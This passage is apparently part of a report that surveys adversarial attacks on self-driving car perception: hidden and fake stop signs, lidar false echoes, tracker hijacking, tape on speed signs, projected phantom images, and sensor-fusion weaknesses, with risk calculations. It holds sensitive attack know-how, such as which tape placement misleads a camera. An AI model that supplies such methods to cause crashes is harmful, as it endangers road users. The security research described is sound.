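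They also corrected how often each size counted. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length of the camera in pixels. If the car starts at distance $D_0$ and drives at a steady speed $v$ while the camera takes $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames before the sign reaches size $s$ is

$$F = \Big(D_0 - \frac{fL}{s}\Big)\frac{\eta}{v}, \qquad \frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}$$

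The car therefore gets four times as many frames around one size as around twice that size. Earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common, which gave too much weight to the large, close views. With both changes the car began to run stop signs:

| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
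| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The last column averages 72%, excluding speeds at which the car did not reliably stop for a clean sign. The reported increase of "around 70%" is therefore a rise from zero to about seven runs in ten. The correction for size frequency alone would have brought the average to about 20%, and the restricted range alone to about 28%. The attack worked better at higher speeds because a faster car must start braking farther away, where the sign is small and easy to hide.

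How hard the car brakes matters for the same reason. At 35 mph with braking of 6 m/s², the original attack on YOLO v5 never succeeded. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the car needs about 36 metres to stop, and the same attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. Apollo's settings start a track after four detections in a row and drop it after six misses, while Autoware's require three detections and five misses. Across all the tracker and braking settings, the original attack succeeded in 18% of runs and the redesigned one in 98%.

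The zero result does not hold for other objects either. An earlier team had designed a T-shirt with a printed pattern to hide its wearer. In the same simulator, this shirt caused the car to hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%. At 35 mph with YOLO v2, both versions caused a collision in every run.

All of these attacks were white-box, and the car had no lidar that could have detected the pedestrian and no map showing the stop sign. The simulation also treated missed detections of the sign as independent from frame to frame, but real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, which makes a tracker more likely to lose the object.

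### False echoes for lidar

An attacker can fire a laser at a lidar sensor to make it record a point where nothing reflected the sensor's own light. The timing of this false echo determines how far away the point appears. Light travels 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, and the sensor halves that distance to account for the round trip, so a false echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the real one places the point 15 metres too far away.

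False points can form a phantom obstacle or replace the points of a real one. In *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021), the attacker can inject up to 200 points within an angle of 10 degrees, and uses them to move an object's points outside its box. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes false echoes that appear to come from closer than the sensor's minimum range. The sensor keeps these instead of the genuine echoes because they are stronger, then discards them as too close, leaving no points from the object.

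To create phantom walls or use the 2022 trick, an attacker must know when the lidar fires. Older sensors fire on a fixed schedule that is often in the manufacturer's datasheet. Newer ones vary the timing at random. Some also use *pulse fingerprinting*, in which the sensor sends pulses in pairs with a changing interval and rejects echoes that do not match it. These measures defeat attacks that depend on synchronisation, but not a cruder attack that fires so many pulses that some always drown out the real echoes. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of lidar attacks, this attack adapts the older method of blinding the sensor with a continuous laser.

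Until recently, lidar spoofing experiments took place at close range. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues list eight earlier studies in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025. The longest range in those studies was 15 metres, and the fastest approaching car drove at 5 km/h. Their own device stands at the roadside, finds the car's lidar with an infrared camera and keeps an array of lasers aimed at it from up to 110 metres away.

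| Test | Lidar | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian | Livox Horizon (newer) | 60 km/h | Hidden in at least 96% of frames down to 20 m |
| Hide a pedestrian | Hesai AT128 (newer, with fingerprinting) | 60 km/h | Hidden in at least 87% of frames down to 30 m |
| Create a phantom wall | Velodyne VLP-32c (older) | 60 km/h | About 1,000 false points at 20 to 30 m |
| Hide an inflatable car | Velodyne VLP-32c | 5 km/h | The car drove into it |
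| Create a phantom wall | Velodyne VLP-32c | 15 km/h | The car stopped and stayed there |

The 60 km/h tests were open-loop, meaning the car carried the lidar but did not act on its detections. Their implications for safety therefore have to be calculated with the stopping formula. A car at 60 km/h that first detects a pedestrian at 20 metres and reacts in 0.3 seconds must brake at about 9.3 m/s² to stop in time, which is close to the limit on a dry road.

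The fingerprinting sensor was harder to fool. The ordinary high-frequency attack removed at most about 20% of its points, because faster firing overheats the attacker's laser. Sato and colleagues therefore let the laser cool whenever the lidar was scanning elsewhere. At 20 to 30 metres, the improved attack hid the pedestrian in 50% of frames at 60 km/h, but the detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of frames with no attack, so this result doesn't show that the attack worked at that range. It did have an effect at longer distances. Manufacturers can't simply keep adding pulses to the fingerprint, because that would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

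In the last two tests Autoware was driving, and Sato and colleagues describe them as the first laser attacks on a car controlled by such a system. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of the inflatable car without the attack, but drove into it with the attack. These tests followed the error from the sensor to a collision, but at walking pace, with an older sensor, and on a vehicle whose obstacle detection simply grouped nearby lidar points and had no camera to check them against. Sato and colleagues think the same would very likely happen at higher speeds. The two sets of tests support this for a car that relies on lidar alone, though nobody has combined them in one experiment.

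### Turning the tracker against the car

An attacker can exploit the memory that lets a tracker keep following an object when the detector misses it for a few frames. For example, a projected pattern might shift the detected box of the car ahead slightly to one side over several frames. The Kalman filter registers the shift as movement. When the pattern stops, the track keeps drifting, the correct detections no longer match it, and the tracker treats the real car as a new object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this *tracker hijacking* in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks and defences. Most demonstrations assume a car with only cameras, and the attack requires a consistent shift.

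A less precise attack changes the label instead. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a recorded drive with the tracker AB3DMOT, switching a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and deleted the old one for the car. The new track was too short for the prediction program to use, so the car had no predicted path. Uber's software in Tempe lost a pedestrian's history in much the same way when the label kept changing, without any attacker. Apollo and Autoware also consider an object's type when matching detections to tracks, so they could be vulnerable to this attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test what a planner would do next.

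Prediction can enlarge a small error or remove it. A phantom vehicle at medium range may have no effect if it appears stationary, but if it appears to move towards the car's lane, the software may predict a collision and brake. This could matter for laser attacks, because it is difficult to create convincing objects close to a modern lidar. But the attacker has to keep up the deception. In an earlier study cited by Zhang and colleagues, sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

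### What combining sensors prevents

If an attack removes a van from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. This is the usual response to concerns about attacks on a single sensor, but there is little evidence for or against it. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines sensors.

How much the second sensor helps depends on how the software settles disagreements. If the software accepts a detection from either sensor, an attacker must fool both to hide the van but only one to create a phantom. If it requires both to agree, the reverse is true. Real systems weigh the sensors in more complicated ways, often inside a neural network, but they can't avoid this trade-off altogether.

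Two kinds of attack have fooled systems that combine camera and lidar. In one, researchers designed a physical object whose shape misleads both sensors at once. The other targets only the lidar, by adding false points to its data. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles*, software can usually recognise false points that are far out of place in the camera image, but not points that an attacker puts in a carefully chosen part of the camera's view. A camera measures direction much better than distance, so false points on the same line of sight as a real car can match the image and still make the software misjudge the car's distance.

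Combining sensors also creates an error that a single sensor can't have, because data from one sensor can lag behind data from another. Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in BEVFusion, the camera and lidar detector that Kaul's team also tested. BEVFusion then misplaced some vehicles and missed one only 10 metres ahead, although the camera images were up to date. Published attacks that overload the perception software have caused delays of more than eight seconds. A simple time stamp check should catch a delay that long and turn it into a total failure, which is safer.

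### Errors of equal size

Few studies compare random and deliberate errors directly, but tests by Wang and colleagues come close. In these tests, the original attack on YOLO v2 had an average success rate of 71.2%. Correcting only for how often each sign size occurs raised the rate to 74.2%, but violations at 25 mph rose from none to nine in ten runs. The number of missed frames hardly changed, but more of them fell at the distances where the car had to decide.

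Position errors show a similar pattern. When Tanaka's team moved every nearby object 0.6 metres closer to a simulated car, its driving score did not fall. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a group of cars that share lidar data, in which one malicious car introduces position errors of no more than half a metre. By making a vehicle in the next lane appear closer to the victim's lane, it made the victim brake on 9 of 12 clear roads. In the worst case of a second attack, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before a collision. The two experiments used different software and traffic, so the comparison is loose, but a half-metre error can clearly do more harm when an attacker chooses the vehicle and the direction than a slightly larger error applied to every nearby object.

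Random fault injection, like a fleet's crash record, can therefore show only how a system copes with ordinary faults.

### How the test systems differ from real cars

Researchers often connect a published detector, tracker and prediction program and treat the result as a self-driving car. Zhang and colleagues show that driving software such as Apollo can work quite differently. Several attacks target neural networks that predict where other vehicles will go, but Apollo uses such a network only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. Elsewhere it mostly assumes that vehicles follow their lane. One attack placed objects around a parked car to make the software predict that the car would drive off. Apollo may not predict any movement for an object that slow, so the attack would probably have no effect.

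The experiments also cover few scenarios. Nascimento and colleagues simulated one crossing, and Wang and colleagues simulated one approach to a stop sign in sunshine. Ten runs per setting are too few to rule out an attack that works one time in five.

Nearly all of this work concerns systems with separate programs for detection, tracking and planning. Zhang and colleagues leave end-to-end networks out of their survey, although such networks now drive many cars on the road. Faults are harder to inject into these networks because they may have no list of objects to corrupt. Wang and colleagues name commercial systems such as Tesla's as an important next target for whole-system tests.

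## Attacks tested on cars that people can buy

Anyone can rent a production car and put an altered sign in front of it, but interpreting the result is harder because researchers can usually observe only the dashboard display and the car's movements. Tests with altered signs also depend on black-box transfer, which means that an alteration designed to fool one model must also fool the car's model, which the researchers can't inspect. The broadest published test of this kind is the study of commercial sign readers that Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025.

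### Two successes in 30 combinations

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. One recognizes only stop signs, two recognize only speed limit signs, and one recognizes both. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers disclose only that the four cars come from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

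The team tested hiding attacks on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. It rebuilt the attacks by Eykholt's, Zhao's and Jia's groups, the only ones shown in physical tests to transfer to black-box systems, and designed each on two detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. It tried the resulting six patterns on each of the five pairings of a car with a sign it can read, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

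The cars drove at 5 mph across the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, either before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. The cars displayed unaltered signs correctly in every run. Map data could not have helped, because the signs were put up only for the test.

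| Attack | Black-box transfer in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful attacks hid the stop sign from the car that reads both stop signs and speed limit signs, each in all three runs. No pattern hid the speed limit sign from the same car. Jia's attack failed in every test, although the University of Maryland's *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system* includes pictures of it fooling a brand-new car of an unnamed model. Wang and colleagues say Jia's team tried each attack on that car only once.

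The 6.67% is a share of combinations, not the chance that an altered sign fools a passing car. An attacker targeting one particular model can rent it, try several patterns and keep the best. On the vulnerable car, two of the six stop-sign patterns worked every time. An attack meant for any passing car is much less likely to work.

Three runs per combination is also very few. A pattern that works half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 combinations that failed may work some of the time. The comparison with 51.6% is inexact, because the original papers counted frames, while this test counted whole approaches to a sign. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because it includes every car sold by all five brands, and the team tested only one model from each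 of four.

The tests also checked only what the dashboard displayed. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team works, warns in its press release that such attacks can make cars ignore road commands, brake suddenly or speed. That could happen in a car that acts on the signs it reads, but these tests didn't measure it.

### Why one detection can be enough

To investigate the low success rate, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time, even after a one-second view and a minute's wait. A stop sign stayed on the dashboard until the car had passed the spot, while a speed limit appeared only as the car passed it. The fourth car, which reads only stop signs, never kept the sign in memory for 20 seconds.

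Suppose a car with this kind of memory gets $n$ separate chances to detect a sign on its approach, and the attack fools it at each one with probability $p$. A hiding attack must succeed at every chance, but an appearing attack needs only one success:

$$P_{\text{hiding}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{appearing}} = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a hiding attack has a 90% success rate on each of ten chances and must work every time, it succeeds overall with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so even with a 10% success rate on each chance it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. That makes it nearly twice as likely to affect the car, although it looks far weaker when measured image by image.

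The formulas treat the chances as independent, but real misses tend to cluster. If every chance had the same outcome as the first, the two attacks would succeed 90% and 10% of the time. Real approaches fall between these two cases.

Wang and colleagues use a version that lets the success rate vary with distance. They divide the distance $d$ from which the detector can find an unaltered sign into $k$ equal bands, and measure the share of frames $f_i$ in which the attack works in each. If the car drives at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to detect and store a sign, it has $d/(vt)$ chances, spread evenly over the bands:

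$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} f_i^{\,d/(kvt)}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - f_i)^{\,d/(kvt)}$$

SysHA is the estimated success rate of a hiding attack on a car with sign memory, and SysAA is the equivalent rate for an appearing attack. An attack that always works in one half of the approach and never in the other has an average success rate of 50% per frame, but its SysHA is 0% and its SysAA is 100%.

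The team printed the three hiding attacks on stop signs, measured them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and calculated SysHA for speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The white-box columns below show results for the detector each attack was designed for, and the transfer columns show the average for six other detectors.

| Hiding attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, SysHA |
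|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

For two of the attacks, SysHA is unexpectedly higher for transfer than for the detector the attacker knew. A few easily fooled detectors among the six can raise the transfer average.

Zhao's appearing attack changes in the other direction. In the white-box test, it fooled the detector in only about a third as many frames as Zhao's hiding attack, but its SysAA was 87.6%, and 64.2% in the transfer test. Memory also means that refinements to appearing attacks add little. Zhao's team had nested a small pattern inside a larger one so that the fake sign would work both near and far. When Wang and colleagues added this to Eykholt's appearing attack, the success rate per frame rose from under 70% to over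 80%, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

These revised rates all depend on $t$, which nobody has measured precisely. The parking test showed that one second is enough, so the team averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. For Zhao's white-box hiding attack at 30 mph, the 45.1% in the table is an average of calculated rates that range from 0.1% if $t$ is 0.05 seconds to about 70% if it is 1 second.

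Sign memory is probably only part of the reason the attacks failed on real cars, and Wang and colleagues call it one potential factor. It can't explain why all six patterns failed on the car without this memory, and the only car they fooled has it. Some patterns may have transferred badly to unfamiliar software.

The low test speed also made signs easier for the cars to detect. A car has seven times as long to detect a sign at 5 mph as at 35 mph, so a hiding attack that failed on the roof might work on a street. The low speed also makes the two successes more impressive. The vulnerable car took about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres. If it had one chance per second to detect the sign, a pattern that prevented detection at 90% of those chances would have had a less than 2% probability of hiding the sign in all three runs.

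The team doesn't know why this car did worse than research detectors. It suggests that the manufacturer may have wanted fewer false alarms, so the software might require more certainty before it reports a stop sign.

The team did not try appearing attacks on the cars, or attacks that change one sign into another. An attack that changes a speed limit would have to work close to the sign if the car replaces its stored reading with later ones. Otherwise, its success would depend on the first reading.

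### Misread speed limits

Researchers at Harman, a car electronics company, had fooled a production car with altered speed limit signs several years earlier. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes how they generated about 1,500 altered signs, showed them on a television screen, and photographed them from many angles. They kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the views, then chose the most promising by hand and printed them at full size.

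An unnamed production car drove past the signs on a test track in Israel's Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled its sign reader, and did so on almost every lap. The team recorded the reader's output from the car's internal data network, so the result doesn't show how the car would have driven in response. The paper includes no reply from the manufacturer.

The gap between 40% and 6.67% is weak evidence about whether cars became more resistant. Morgulis's team printed only signs that had already passed a demanding test, and it tried to make the car read the wrong speed, not miss the sign. It counted a sign that the car ignored as a failed attack, but Wang and colleagues would have counted it as a success. Morgulis's team also counted signs that froze the sign reader for about a minute. The cause of the freezing is unknown, and a frozen reader is closer to a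 total failure than to a misread sign, at least if the car can detect that the reader has stopped.

In February 2020 the security company McAfee showed that a misread speed limit could change a car's speed. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes its tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, whose cameras used the EyeQ3 chip from the supplier Mobileye. The researchers first made the car read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph with four stickers they had designed using their own webcam classifier. They then removed stickers one by one and found that a single strip of black tape, about two inches (5 cm) long, had the same effect when it extended the middle bar of the 3. The attack required no knowledge of the car's software, and the final version required no calculated pattern.

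The car displayed the wrong limit and accelerated towards it, but the driver braked well before it reached 85 mph. At that speed, it would have needed about 84 metres to stop, compared with 17 metres at 35 mph. The car accelerated only if the driver double-tapped a lever to switch on cruise control at the detected limit, and apparently only with the first version of that feature. A driver who did this on a 35 mph road would probably notice the mistake within seconds.

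Tesla and Mobileye thanked McAfee but announced no plans to change existing cars. Mobileye said that newer cameras handled such cases, and a 2020 car with its latest camera resisted the attack in what McAfee calls very limited testing. Tesla's newest cars at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read speed signs. Mobileye told Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, that the altered sign could fool human drivers too, and that it had built the system to assist a driver, not replace one. Tesla did not answer Beene's questions.

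The comparison with human drivers is only partly convincing. A person might misread the number at a glance, but would rarely believe that an ordinary 35 mph street had an 85 mph limit. A simple check against the map or the type of road would catch this error, though it might not catch a 25 mph sign that looked like 35.

### Stickers on the road and projected images

Fooling a car's lane detection can directly affect its steering. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how stickers on the road surface led a Tesla using Autopilot into the oncoming lane. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* reports that the car was a Model S 75 and that there were three stickers. In the terms used for signs, this was an appearing attack, because the software detected a lane line that did not exist. Morgulis and colleagues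 point out that the lab had not shown the attack working in real driving conditions.

Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. But Elon Musk called the research "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post. Tesla's answer is weaker for steering than for a misread speed limit, because a driver has several seconds to notice that the car is speeding up, while a car that drifts sideways at one metre per second can be well into the next lane after two seconds.

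In 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed in *Phantom of the ADAS* that images could make a Tesla brake. A Model X with Tesla's Hardware 2.5 computer braked for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road at night. A Tesla with the newer Hardware 3 stopped in the middle of the road after a stop sign appeared briefly in an advertisement on a digital screen. The team also made the Mobileye 630, a warning device that doesn't control the car, show the driver false speed limits and alerts.

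An image had to appear for 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla reliably and for an eighth of a second to fool the Mobileye device, according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, Ben-Gurion University's reprint of a WIRED report. Nassi and colleagues also mention a Tesla stopping for a 125-millisecond image. These times support the idea that an appearing attack needs to succeed only briefly, although the team did not test how long either system stored the sign. If $t$ were 0.42 seconds, Zhao's white-box hiding attack would be at about 43% at 30 mph.

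The Tesla had cameras and radar, but the radar could not have detected a projected pedestrian. The team thinks the software accepted the camera's detection anyway, on the principle that braking for nothing is better than hitting someone. Nassi concedes that requiring the sensors to agree would probably cause some accidents.

Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at Cruise, argued that cars with lidar would not mistake such images for real objects because lidar measures distance. That is a good argument for the projected pedestrian, but lidar helps no more against a stop sign on a billboard than against a printed poster. The team had no lidar car to test. As a camera-only defence, it trained four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. Together they recognised 99.4% of the fake objects and rejected no real ones, but this was on the team's own data,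 not in a production car.

Tesla told the team that Autopilot is for "a fully attentive driver" who is ready to take over. Mobileye disputed that there was any flaw. In Ben-Gurion University's *Signs from above*, which concerns a sign projected from a drone, one researcher says the company argued that the camera had worked correctly because it had detected an image of a sign. This is defensible for a device that only displays a speed limit. The researcher says the company considered the same level of recognition good enough for semi-autonomous cars, which is much harder to defend if the car brakes in response to a projected sign.

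### Tests on newer cars

Tesla has replaced its driving software since these demonstrations, and newer models have different cameras and computers. There are few public tests of deliberate deception on these cars, and most are informal.

The best-known test is in a March 2025 video by the YouTuber Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer. He had a Tesla drive at a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead, and with Autopilot on, the car went through it. *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI failures, classifies the event as a hazard rather than an incident because the wall was a prop and nobody was hurt.

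Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of the more advanced Full Self-Driving. Tangermann reports in *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall* that another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, then repeated the test with Full Self-Driving on. A Model Y with Hardware 3 did not show the wall on its display, and Paul braked to avoid hitting it. A Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 and software version 13.2.8 detected the wall and stopped.

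The result suggests that a car can detect such a wall with cameras alone, and that many older Teslas may be unable to. But Paul compared only two vehicles, and they differed in more than their computers. A painted wall is also very large and conspicuous, so the Cybertruck's success doesn't show how it would respond to a small pattern optimised to fool its software.

Academic work on newer cars has mostly not tested the cars' own decisions. *PaniCar* (2025) examines how flashing emergency lights disturb object detection, and includes footage from the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The confidence of three research detectors run on this footage rose and fell as the lights on a parked Honda flashed, but the researchers did not test Tesla's software. *MetAdv* (2025) presents a platform for adversarial tests that combines simulation with physical vehicles. It lists Tesla among the compatible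 systems, but this does not show whether any attack works on a Tesla.

However, outside researchers can test a complete production car's driving without the manufacturer's help. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving at Mcity, a test track in Michigan. The tests used a dummy vehicle and a dummy child on low, motorised platforms that a car can drive over without damage. The only equipment added to the Tesla was a precise satellite positioning receiver, which triggered each scenario at the right moment.

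The Tesla drove at about 20 mph and passed all ten sampled cases, none of which involved an attempt to deceive it. With only ten cases, its failure rate could still be as high as about one in four (at 95% confidence). The same method could measure whether an altered sign or a projected pedestrian changes how a current car drives, which a dashboard display can't show.

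## What changes when the errors are intended

An attacker who wants a self-driving car to crash has little to gain from disabling it, for example by covering a camera, because that can trigger a safe fallback. A stop sign altered to escape detection triggers no alarm, so the planner plans a smooth path through the junction and the car follows it accurately.

Causing erroneous behaviour therefore seems a better aim for such an attacker than causing total failure. But this depends on cars detecting when a sensor is blinded and on the fallback being safe. Cars don't always detect it, because in the Tesla crashes in glare and fog the driver got no alert or got one only just before impact. The fallback can also leave a car stopped in the street, as happened in San Francisco in 2023 when protesters put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars.

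### Cones on bonnets

That July, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise. In one case KQED describes, the car's side lights began to flash orange and it stayed where it was. *Self-Driving Taxis Targeted by Activists in San Francisco* (Hope, 2023) says the cones confuse the sensors. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* adds that the cars stay stuck until a technician resets them.

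This interference was deliberate, but it caused the opposite of a believable false detection, because the cars stopped and the companies soon knew about it. The group told people to choose empty cars, according to Fortune (2023). Mission Local, whose reporter watched the group stop a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street, reported that company crews could arrive within about ten minutes.

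A car that stops in the middle of a street can still put people at risk. The activists themselves complained that robotaxis block buses and emergency vehicles, and US regulators now share that complaint. On 8 July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to developers about driverless cars that had driven into emergency scenes or "blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters". Waymo was clearly the main target, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* points out that human drivers who do this can be fined or even jailed.

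Texas had already tightened its rules on driverless fleets in response to such incidents, and the fleets will need licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). A coned car that a crew frees in ten minutes would be well within that limit, but that is a long wait for someone who needs an ambulance.

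On a freeway, a forced stop could be as dangerous as a missed sign. The Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, and an attacker can choose where to make a car stop just as they can choose which sign to alter. But total failure gives people a chance to respond, while a believable false detection may go unnoticed until the collision. After a total failure, the operator knows that something is wrong, other drivers may see hazard lights, and someone can come and move the car.

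### What intention does to the risk

A simple calculation shows how much an attacker can change the odds. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a situation is dangerous if a car misses a stop sign while cross traffic is close enough to hit it:

$$p_{\text{danger}} = p_{\text{miss}} \times p_{\text{traffic}}$$

| | Ordinary sign | Attacked sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car misses the sign | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
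| Cross traffic is dangerously close | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
| Both at once | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 |

The risk at the attacked sign is 20,000 times as high. Altering the sign multiplies the risk by 1,000, and choosing a busy junction, which takes no technical skill, multiplies it by another 20. Missing a sign and meeting traffic are mostly unrelated events in ordinary driving, but the attacker makes them happen in the same place.

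That doesn't mean attacks would dominate the total. If a share $q$ of all approaches is to attacked signs, attacks and accidents cause equally many dangerous situations when

$$q \times \frac{1}{50} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

Suppose a fleet approaches a million stop signs a day. Accidental misses then cause about one dangerous situation a day. One altered sign would cause as many if 50 of the fleet's cars passed it daily, which is not many for a busy street. But if a road crew cleans the sign after one day and nobody attacks another that year, the attack adds one dangerous situation to the year's roughly 365 accidental ones, an increase of less than 0.3%. The danger from an altered sign therefore depends about as much on how long it stays up as on how well the alteration works.

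The least certain number in the table is the one-in-ten chance of missing an attacked sign. It is the chance of missing the sign during the car's whole approach, not in a single image. Many production cars remember a sign after detecting it once, which makes hiding it harder. On the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, most patterns never worked, while two worked every time on one model. Even if the average across such cars were 10%, it would not be the rate for any one of them.

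### Cars that fail together

When every car in a fleet runs the same software, a 10% miss rate could mean that each car independently has a one-in-ten chance of missing an altered sign. The probability that at least five of the next ten cars miss it is then about 0.16%. The rate could also mean that the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding a pattern that works on every car, in which case the probability that all ten miss the sign is 10%. The expected number of misses among the ten cars is one in both cases, but a cluster of crashes is far more likely in the second.

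Shared software can also make errors easier to find and fix. If several cars from one fleet run the same stop sign, the company has several recordings of the place and a good reason to review them. It can then route its cars around the junction or send them all a fix, which is faster than retraining human drivers.

Sensors can also lose their independence. The chance that a camera and a lidar both miss an object is

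$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{camera misses}) \times P(\text{lidar misses, given that the camera does})$$

If two sensors each miss one object in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both miss the same object one time in a million. That estimate is optimistic even without an attacker, because heavy fog affects both sensors. If somebody designs an object to mislead both at once, the second sensor may almost always miss it when the first does, and most of the benefit of having two sensors disappears.

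*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes an object of this kind, a 3D-printed shape intended to go undetected by a car, which would then hit it. The usual white-box calculation can't handle the physical sensing or the way lidar software summarises points by grid cell, so the researchers devised a method that gets around both. The shapes fooled the sensor-combining software in open-source driving systems, including software they were not designed for.

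According to *Navigating Threats*, other researchers have used a reflecting object to hide a nearby vehicle from lidar, camera and radar at once. Such objects have to be placed at particular positions and angles, which would be hard to arrange around a moving car but easier around a parked one. Because one attack can fool several sensors, it is unsafe to calculate the chance that they all fail by multiplying their error rates as if the errors were unrelated. A second sensor still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to fool both.

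A repair may also reduce risk less when an attacker is causing the errors. Fixing the most common accidental failure lowers the total number of failures, but an attacker whose sticker pattern is blocked can look for another. The risk then falls only to the extent that the next pattern is harder to find or less effective. The company can't predict this reduction from its fleet's past mileage, because the attacker can study the cars over those same miles.

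### Easier ways to cause a crash

The most common objection is that an attacker has simpler options, such as unscrewing a stop sign, hanging a bin bag over it or dropping a rock from a bridge. These methods don't require a copy of the detector or a colour printer, and they also work on human drivers.

The reply seems right about someone who just wants to hurt people. The cone protests also support it, because people angry enough at robotaxis to run into traffic chose the easiest method available. McAfee's strip of black tape suggests the gap in effort can be small, but only after the researchers had spent time finding out what a particular camera would misread.

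An attacker with a narrower aim may have reason to alter a stop sign rather than remove it. A missing sign endangers everyone except, perhaps, a driverless car that has the sign on its map. A few stickers might endanger only one company's cars, which could appeal to someone with a grudge against that company. People can still read the altered sign, so it may go unfixed for longer than a missing one. After a crash, the company may look responsible, at least until someone examines the sign.

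The reply is also about motives, but the detector has this weakness whatever anyone intends. Dirt, graffiti or an unusual advertisement could occasionally have the same effect by accident.

Researchers, security companies and a YouTuber carried out the best-known demonstrations of fooled production cars to expose a weakness rather than to hurt anyone. The cone protesters interfered with cars on public streets, but they wanted the cars to stand still. It is hard to establish how often someone has maliciously fooled a detector, because a successful attack can look just like an ordinary missed sign. An investigator would have to suspect the sign and get to it before the stickers came off. A count of confirmed cases would therefore probably be too low.

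### Which standard covers a fooled detector

Carmakers divide safety work among several standards according to what causes the danger, and a fooled detector doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

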